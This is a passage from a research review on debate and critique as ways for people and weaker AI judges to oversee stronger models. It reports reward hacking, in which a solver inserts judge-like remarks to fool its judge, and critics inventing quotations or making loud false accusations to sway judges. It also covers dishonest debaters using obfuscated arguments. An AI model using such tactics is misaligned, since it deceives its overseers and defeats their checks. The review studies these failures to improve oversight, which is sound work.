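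A verified quotation shows only that the words are in the story, not what they mean in context or whether the rest of the story contradicts them. If the question is whether the captain trusted the pilot, a debater can accurately quote the captain claiming to and leave out that the captain was lying.

Michael and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. Single advisers quoted more new text per round than both debaters combined (402 characters against 362), yet their judges did worse. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Judges did better in debates because a second debater had also read the story and had a reason to point out what the first left out.

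Judges also overlooked true objections. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each wrong verdict in their debates. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough, and a verdict could have several causes. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The honest debater was often at fault too, and failed to use important evidence in 46%. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error in their debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations.

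In both experiments, software or the debate platform had already certified the quotations, and the judge had no way to check anything else. The experiments show that people can make good use of evidence certified for them, but not whether judges will check evidence for themselves.

### Judges who already have a view

The judges of those stories had no opinion beforehand, which is unusual. Someone reviewing an AI system's work has normally seen it already and expects it to be mostly right.

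In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges so that about half of them started with a false belief. The debates concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without certified quotations. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

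The debates therefore corrected more errors than they introduced, but people chose the true statement only 57.6% of the time afterward, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. With nothing to check, the judges changed their minds because one side sounded more convincing.

The results for AI judges were mixed, and the paper's title is slightly too negative about them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it abandoned far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

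Carro and colleagues also gave the AI judges beliefs through their instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with a true belief about the topic, the debates raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it started with a false one, they lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Claude seems to have found support in the debates for whatever it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it started with a false belief, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times in five. Some of this may be because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, though they also told them to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason.

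Perhaps judges would do better if they could look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that most but not all of the answers were right (75% were). They spent about 20 minutes on each question searching the web. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to check. For example, when the question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", participants with the list were told to look up the two words that differed.

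The list didn't help participants, even though they had 20 minutes and could search the web. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Ten people who saw neither the list nor GPT-4's answers also got 73%. Experts who had gone through the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would guide a non-expert well, but for every wrong answer they had found at least one that seemed likely to lead towards the truth.

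In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including participants who could earn $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's answer. This mistake would be easy to make, because an answer with a false conclusion can still contain many true statements.

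Unlike a critic's objections, the lists told people where to look without claiming that anything was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which came closer to real criticism, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. When the model's own answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were right more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and reading both arguments gave no significant advantage across all the questions. Still, the result suggests that judges who trust an answer need a reason to doubt it, and that a list of facts to look up doesn't give them one.

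### AI judges that stop checking

None of these experiments measured how often judges checked a critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this for AI judges by examining their written reasoning. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, then acted as a critic and argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model judged the solution. Without the critic, the judge saw only the solution and the solver's defence of it.

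Elasky and colleagues gave right and wrong solutions equal weight when scoring the judges, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also recorded how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked something out for itself.

| Solver and critic, then judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
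| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic helped the judge to correct errors. The judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the last two pairings, the judges checked less once they had a critic to read. They tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence.

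In those two pairings, the judge stopped checking, but the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so careful checking might not have helped. Either could explain why the critic failed, and with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

In the three successes, the judges scored within three points of the critic, as they would also be expected to if they had simply believed it. A judge that filtered out the critic's mistakes could have scored higher. However, most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, so there were few invented flaws to filter out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how these judges would handle a critic that invents flaws.

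In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed throughout training. The judge's verdicts served as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one version of the experiment, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward went up whenever the solver's went down.

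Overall, objections from a critic with a stake in the outcome did protect the judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by including remarks written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's verdicts became less reliable and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy and largely kept it, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

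Early in training, the critic often accepted a solution as correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It identified steps that the solver had skipped, but it also flagged trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, though they acknowledge that this can be too short to explain a subtle error.

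They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. These objections easily swayed the judge, even though an invented quotation is about as specific and easy to check as an objection can be, since the judge has the solution and only needs to look for the words. A critic that formally satisfies the rule can therefore still mislead a judge.

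Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. This supports the argument that authors should be able to answer a named flaw, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. But Elasky and colleagues found that replies made almost no difference to the verdicts. Their critics had not been trained to win, so they may have bluffed less.

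Judges can also reject true objections. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, but when they rewarded it only for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so accurately. It could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge, and they suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

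### How an objection is written

Judges who don't check the flaws they are shown may rely instead on how an argument is written. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, and a person who hadn't read the story decided who was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments by adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, making them longer, or arranging them to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person.

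Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a wide likely range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant on its own, so we can't tell from this study whether jargon alone makes a false accusation more believable. Lengthening also gave the debater an extra supporting reason, so it didn't test padding alone.

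Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the average piece of rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a critic to win over a judge selects for whatever persuades the judge in much the same way, so the result is a reasonable warning about trained critics.

Only 30% of participants could correctly say which side had used the manipulation. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants were right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Such an order effect would put critics at a disadvantage, because they always speak after the author. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order for each never changed, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories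 were easier.

One finding favours requiring critics to point to specific, checkable flaws. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. This may be because looking for concrete evidence leads judges to better verdicts, or because people who are good at detective stories are more inclined to mention physical evidence.

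Length alone can make criticism look better. In a randomized trial in 2022, Alexander Goldberg, Nihar Shah and colleagues took reviews of scientific papers and made some of them longer without adding any information. They repeated the paper's abstract, wrote out ratings the reviewer had already selected from menus, and announced what the next part of the review would contain. Other researchers rated the padded reviews 4.29 on average on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73, according to Shah's slides for *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, a 2025 session at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

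The raters also scored the padded reviews 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale for how well they backed up their claims, though the padding contained no support. That matters to anyone who wants to enforce a specificity rule by having people grade how well critics support their objections. But the raters didn't have to decide whether a paper was sound, so the trial doesn't show that padding would make a conference chair accept a false objection.

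A critique's tone may matter as well. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), GPT-3.5, a much older model, abandoned more of its correct answers when the critique sounded authoritative, and it became no more accurate overall. The model was responding to criticism of its own work, as an author would. An author who gives in to a confident but false objection does the same damage as a judge who believes it, because the author's right of reply then does not correct the error.

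None of these studies varied only the amount of irrelevant detail in an objection, which would most directly test whether specificity itself misleads. Length, jargon and tone are similar to irrelevant detail, and a critic can add any of them to a specific objection without making it more likely to be true.

### Letting a tool do the checking

A defender of the rule can reply that judges needn't be diligent if software does the checking. Software marked Khan and colleagues' quotations by comparing them with the source text, and the same comparison would have exposed the invented quotations that fooled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need their own versions, such as simulators for mathematical arguments and experimental data for physics. In programming, a critic can supply an input that it says will crash the program, and a computer can run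 the program on that input.

It matters whether the tool runs automatically or the judge has to use it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study could open any website, and they ended up more confident in wrong answers. They had to choose what to search for and interpret the results, which left plenty of room for confirmation bias. A tool that runs before the judge reads the objection, and reports whether the quotation exists or the program crashed, leaves much less room for it.

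But someone still has to decide what to test. Recchia and colleagues also tried to automate fact-checking. Their system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break an answer into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and had Claude combine the results into a verdict. It was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. This was one attempt with an old model, and better systems may succeed. But a system that checks each claim correctly can still miss an error if the decisive claim isn't on its list, or if the error lies in how the claims fit together.

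The tool's standard can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the transcripts exposed cases where the automatic tests didn't match the task's instructions. A program could therefore follow the instructions and still fail. In those cases, a judge who always sided with the tests would have rejected the critic's valid objection to them.

Where a suitable tool exists, the rule could go further and require that the tool has already checked the objection. A bluff would then fail even if the judge was lazy or easily impressed. This would suit crashes, failed tests and misquotations. It would help much less with the missing control group, because software could report that a study has none, but a person would still have to decide whether the conclusion needs one. Khan and colleagues also point out that a strong model may know things that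 it can't easily cite and that no particular tool can verify. A critic whose objection rests on that kind of knowledge may be right even though no tool can confirm it.

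## Knowing that something is wrong without knowing where

The main argument against the specificity rule concerns critics of this kind, who are right that something is wrong but can't show a judge what it is. It needs four premises:

1. Some critics can tell that work is flawed without being able to state the flaw.
2. When they say so, the work is flawed more often than the base rate, which is the share of all such work that is flawed.
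3. The rule would silence these critics, not lead them to produce specific objections.
4. A judge can make good use of a warning that names no flaw.

The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false. Suppose a third of the proofs sent to a journal are wrong. A critic who distrusts every proof will be right a third of the time, but the editor will learn nothing from the warnings. And if a critic could find the flaw with another hour's work, the critic should get the hour, and then requiring a specific flaw does no harm.

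### Comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques

Saunders and colleagues devised a way to test whether a model can detect more than it can state. They compared its critiques with its performance as a discriminator, which says whether work is flawed without saying why. One model did both jobs, so a difference could not come from the discriminator being a more capable model than the critic. The test has four steps:

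1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. As the discriminator, it estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw. The researchers keep the answer with the lower probability.
3. As the critic, it writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. People rate the answers that the two methods kept.

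The discriminator-critic gap is the amount by which the discriminator's choices beat the critic's. Suppose a summary of a story's setting leaves out that the story takes place inside a video game. If the model marks the summary down when acting as the discriminator, but can only quibble about its wording when acting as the critic, the discriminator will tend to choose better summaries than the critic.

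The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which every clause of a long formula must be true. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading-comprehension test, so on those tasks using critiques to choose answers worked better than using verdicts. Larger models wrote better critiques of summaries, but the gap did not shrink.

People discarded the invalid critiques, so the critic could try an objection it had little confidence in and lose nothing if it was wrong. The discriminator had no such help, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. But the test may also make the gap look larger, because a discriminator may react to style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise the writing habits of a labeller whose summaries tend to have more faults, and mark a summary down without noticing any fault in it.

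A discriminator that works this way beats the base rate, so its warnings are somewhat useful. But they aren't based on an objection that a better critic could state, and an author could avoid them by writing in another style. The positive gap shows that the verdicts contained information the critiques lacked, but not that this information was about a flaw.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues looked for the gap in code and found cases where critics did better than discriminators. They trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had planted a bug in a program, using as much extra data as they could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge.

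So a critic can state flaws that a discriminator confidently overlooks. But McAleese and colleagues selected these cases because the discriminator had failed on them, so it could not have done well. To measure the gap, they would also have needed the cases where the discriminator was right and the critic found nothing, which they left to future work.

### Rejecting a proof at the wrong step

Several newer benchmarks score models on both their verdict and where they locate the error. For *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the first wrong step, if any, in AI-written proofs of 350 olympiad problems. Each model had to answer "correct" or give the number of the first wrong step. A valid proof counts the same towards the verdict and location scores, so the two differ only when a model rejects an invalid proof but misidentifies the first wrong step.

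| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right step | Invalid proofs rejected at the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 56 |
| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 42 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 78 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 81 |

These look like critics who know that something is wrong without knowing where, but there are other explanations. The model may have found a real error later in the proof, which the benchmark counts as a miss. Or it may have objected to a sound step and been right about the proof by luck. Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on AI oversight has mostly scored verdicts and paid far less attention to whether a judge who rejects flawed work has found the actual flaw. A model that rejects bad proofs for the wrong reasons may do much worse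 on other kinds of proofs.

A better procedure also turned some of these rejections into specific objections. Wang and colleagues' system splits each step of a proof into smaller moves, picks out the suspicious ones and translates the claims behind them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With it, GPT-5.4 reached the right verdict on 93.7% of the proofs and found the right step in 81.4%. The number of invalid proofs it rejected at the wrong step fell from 56 to 43.

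Lean checks only the statement it receives. If that statement differs from what the proof claimed, Lean may confirm an objection to a claim the author never made, which is no use. The system therefore also scores how faithful each translation is. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the faithfulness requirement, GPT-5.4 found the right step in only 70.9% of cases, slightly fewer than without the system.

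Finding where an error began is also hard in the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The benchmark's developers suspect that one early mistake causes many later steps to be wrong too, making the first error harder to find.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models transcripts of failed runs by teams of agents and asked which step caused the failure. Opus 5 identified the right step in 50.8% of the short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 35.7% of the long ones, which averaged 29. However, it identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long transcripts. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long transcripts, so these figures are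 rough. Still, a developer who knows the fault lies with the agent that writes the code has much less to read, even if the critic can't identify the step.

Errors are even harder to locate in whole research papers. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 cases in which an AI system inserted an error that undermines one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, identified the error in 39.1% of cases when it could suggest ten passages. Nobody asked the models to judge only whether a paper contained an error, so the result doesn't show whether they detected errors they couldn't locate.

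Critics also fail in the opposite way, pointing to the right place without knowing whether anything is wrong there. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes that differed in one sentence, for example in the bacterium named as the cause of an infection. A model succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the false note and cleared the true one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs, and 13 of the models averaged less than that.

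On one of the English test sets, the models often flagged both the flawed note and the correct one. In about 70% of these failures, on average, the model had cited the false sentence in the flawed note. In 38%, it had also cited the matching sentence in the correct note and called it an error. The models may cite the diagnosis because it stands out. Whatever the reason, a judge can't take an accurate quotation of the flawed line as a sign that the critic understood the flaw.

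### Tampered study designs

If critics often sensed flaws that they couldn't state, many of their correct verdicts would come with poor reasons. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to look for this. An AI system wrote short descriptions of experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers, then made a second version of each description with one flaw added, such as test data that leaks into training. The typical description is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of it.

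Models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs. They saw every pair twice, once in each order, and scored only if they were right both times. Opus 5 did this for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. These pairs are harder than average because the researchers removed those that a panel of models found easy. The researchers also estimate, from reviews by people with graduate training in the field, that 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the apparent mistakes are defensible.

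In ordinary use, a critic sees one proposal, without a sound version to compare it with. To imitate this, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This supports the premise that such judgements beat guessing, but a judge who relied on them would make many mistakes.

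The researchers also checked the models' reasons in 8,781 cases where a model chose correctly in one order but not the other. Lucky guesses are most likely in these cases. A second model, which knew the planted flaw, read the reasoning behind each correct choice. The reasoning identified the flaw and why it mattered in 85.5% of cases, picked out the right part of the design for a different reason in 14.4%, and found no flaw in 0.1%.

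So when these models chose the right design, they could nearly always locate the flaw in the other one. This is evidence against their having much unstated knowledge, but the test makes flaws easy to state. A model can compare the two versions to find the sentence that differs, and every flaw comes from a single edit. A critic reading one long paper with a fault spread across it has neither advantage.

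The models' mistakes tended to come later. A model would often name the flaw and then choose the flawed design anyway, perhaps because the practice was common in the field. Some models treated detail as a sign of rigour. One preferred a design that leaked information about the right answers because it disclosed the leak, while the original didn't specify its procedure. This is worrying if AI judges are to enforce a specificity rule, because a judge that rewards detail in a study design may also reward it in an objection, whether or not the objection matters.

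### When a hunch deserves trust

Some people do seem to detect problems before they can explain them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition and Klein for studying firefighters and other experts who rely on it, but they found that they mostly agreed.

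On their account, intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, often without the expert noticing the cue. This works only if the surroundings are regular enough for cues to predict what happens next and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead cannot. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when these conditions aren't met.

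Kahneman and Klein reviewed other people's research, so they offer no figure for how often a good hunch is right, but their conditions help identify which critics are worth hearing. A programmer who senses a bug usually finds out within days whether they were right, while someone who doubts a forecast about the economy in 2050 will wait a long time for feedback. An AI critic may have received feedback on far more examples than any person, but its hunches deserve trust only on work that resembles those examples.

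Nurses are the best-studied case. Hospitals often let nurses call for help just because they are worried. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes worry as a reason to escalate care when other clinical signs don't show that a patient is getting worse. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measures how well worry predicts trouble. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again when it changed. The study covers 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts.

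The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers, who didn't know the scores, checked the records of each case, and a majority confirmed 380 (77%). Reviewers confirmed 79% of the cases raised by nurses with more than a year in the job and 68% of those raised by newer nurses, which fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

Worry also predicted transfers to intensive care. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed one. Within 24 hours of a score of 4, the figure was 5.8%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a signal is among patients who go on to have the outcome than among those who don't. For a score of 4 the ratio was 40.4. To update the base rate, one converts it to odds and multiplies:

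odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 0.0015 by 40.4 gives about 0.061, or a probability of 5.7%, which agrees with the observed rate apart from rounding. Most patients with the highest score still didn't go to intensive care the next day, but the worry may still have been justified, because ward staff can often treat a worsening patient without a transfer.

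The same arithmetic shows that some AI warnings are barely informative. In Zhang and Beheshti's tests, Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the flawed notes on average but also 92.8% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. If one note in ten is flawed, a warning from this model leaves the probability of a flaw at about 10%. Qwen 3-32B, the best of the 15 models at telling the notes in a pair apart, has a ratio of about 1.4, so its warning raises the probability to 14%. A ratio of 40.4 would raise it to 82%. These are fairly small models, and stronger ones would do better, but a critic's warning may still raise the probability too little above the base rate to be useful.

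The study doesn't show that the nurses couldn't explain their worry. They could see the patients' vital signs, and some could presumably have said exactly what was wrong. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate intuition from conscious analysis. A worried nurse also calls for help, which may itself lead to a transfer. Still, the result shows that a single number given without reasons can be quite informative when it comes from someone with the right experience.

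### Asking critics for their reasons

Perhaps nurses and other experts would produce specific objections if pressed. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who cared for premature babies and could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers who took them through particular cases in detail found that they used a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A later review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, collected 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry and grouped them under ten headings. Nurses often reported worry before the vital signs changed.

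This counts against the premise that the rule would only silence such critics, because much of what the nurses knew could be put into words. But trained interviewers had to draw it out afterwards. The review's evidence is also retrospective, so nurses who already knew that a patient had deteriorated may have remembered more signs than they noticed at the time. Nurses have no interviewer with them when they are worried about a patient, and if they had to name a specific sign before anyone came, some of their warnings would be lost.

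AI models sometimes leave flaws out of their final answers even after noting them in their written reasoning. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text point out flaws in what users give them. Across five models, an average of 46% of the problems noted in the reasoning were missing from the final answer. The rate was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GLM-4.6V. A judge who asked these models for specific objections would have a good chance of getting them, so in such cases requiring critics to point to specific flaws might bring out information instead of suppressing it.

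Other knowledge may be present in a model without appearing in its text. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in seven small open models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When they asked Qwen 7B which step had caused a failure in the short transcripts, it was right at most 14.3% of the time, depending on how they asked. A probe trained on its activations picked the right step 47.6% of the time. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

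However, the probe learned from transcripts in which people had marked the failing step, while the model answering the question had no such examples. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from learning which kinds of step tend to fail, rather than from detecting what the model already knew.

To get more information from the model, Zheng and colleagues then identified the parts of the network that attended most strongly to the failing step and strengthened their influence on the parts that produce the answer. With this change, Qwen 7B gave the right step in 30.2% of the short transcripts. But the answer is only a step number, with no account of what went wrong, so a judge would still have to find the fault within that step.

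Asking for reasons can also make a good judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked at places ranging from 1st to 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

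In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing psychology courses were less likely to pick courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler argue that people often don't know why they prefer something. When they have to give reasons, they choose plausible ones that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to match.

If critics behave the same way, a specificity rule affects what they believe as well as which objections they raise. A reviewer who rightly distrusts a study might focus on its small sample because that is easy to criticise, find that the sample is adequate, and drop the suspicion. But the jam-tasting result may not apply to reviewing a proof, which consists mostly of reasoning. The students also gave their reasons before their ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that asking critics for reasons after they have recorded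 a verdict does harm.

AI models tend to do better when they have room to reason. Ebadian and colleagues found that every model they tested at several levels of effort chose the sounder design more often when it wrote more before answering, though with diminishing gains. This makes it unlikely that putting thoughts into words generally harms a model's judgement the way it harmed the students' in Wilson and Schooler's study. The effect could still appear when a model has to defend a verdict to somebody else, which is different from reasoning freely.

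### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known example of a correct warning that failed for lack of proof is the one given before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. Freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, so that hot gas could escape before the seals closed. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest flight so far, when gas had leaked past a seal and left soot behind.

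NASA's managers objected that the link with cold was unproven, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the accident that he had been asked to quantify his concern and could not. He had no data for such low temperatures, and could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

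The engineers had a specific objection, not just an intuition. They had named the part, how it would fail and under what conditions. They also had laboratory results showing that a seal compressed and released at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. But they lacked proof that the seals would fail on this flight. Boisjoly testified that requiring such proof reversed the usual arrangement, in which the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe.

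The engineers could have raised an adequacy objection: no shuttle had flown with seals that cold, so flight experience could not show that the launch was safe. Anyone on the call could have checked this in a minute, and a specificity rule that accepts adequacy objections would have allowed it. The managers applied a much harsher standard that requires a critic to show that the work will fail, not just that its author hasn't shown it to be sound.

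The engineers could also have raised a stronger specific objection. The discussion had focused on the flights with damaged seals, which were spread across a range of temperatures. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The data to support the engineers' concern already existed, but nobody on the call had put it together this way.

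Challenger therefore supports the premise that a demand for proof can silence a correct warning, with deadly consequences. It is much weaker evidence about suspicions that people can't explain, because the engineers could explain theirs. It also doesn't show how often engineers with such worries are right, because presidential commissions don't investigate flights that land safely after managers overrule a worried engineer.

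### Acting on a warning that names no flaw

A nurse's worry is useful partly because someone can easily act on it. A doctor who hears only that a patient doesn't look right can examine the patient and may find the specific problem that the nurse couldn't name. NASA also had a fairly easy option, to wait for warmer weather. A conference chair who hears that a long proof feels wrong has no such easy option and can only find someone to check the whole proof.

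People often don't act on a warning even when acting would take little effort. When a nurse's worry score rose to 4 during a shift on the Mayo Clinic wards, the nurse called a doctor or another senior clinician in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%. Some of the calls may have settled the matter by phone. The clinicians also had no record of how reliable the scores were, since the study was still collecting them. The weight a judge should give such a warning depends on that record and on how much effort checking takes. The later comparison of intermediate rules discusses this further.

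Ebadian and colleagues come closest to testing how an AI judge responds to a bare warning. They took 896 pairs of designs on which at least one of three leading models had failed, and told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, without saying which design or what the flaw was. Both models chose correctly more often than when asked only which design was sounder. Naming the type of flaw, such as data leakage or an unfair comparison, brought the largest further improvement.

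This experiment supports the premise that a judge can use a warning that names no flaw, and it also shows why more specific warnings are better. Knowing that something is wrong makes a judge search harder, but the judge also needs to know what kind of flaw it is to search in the right place. However, the warning was always true, and the judge had only two designs to choose between. A real critic will sometimes warn about sound work, and a judge who searches that work just as hard may reject it over a harmless oddity.

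## Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

A judge who learns that one of two short study designs contains a flaw can search both, but a dishonest author can make that kind of search nearly useless. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop several tricks, such as evasive answers and words that shifted meaning mid-debate, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could say only that some step must be wrong.

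Barnes and Christiano call arguments with a flaw that neither side can find "obfuscated arguments". These are a serious obstacle to supervising AI systems by debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to them as one of the conditions its case for debate depends on.

### The factors of RSA-2048

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a smaller number of the same kind, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor.

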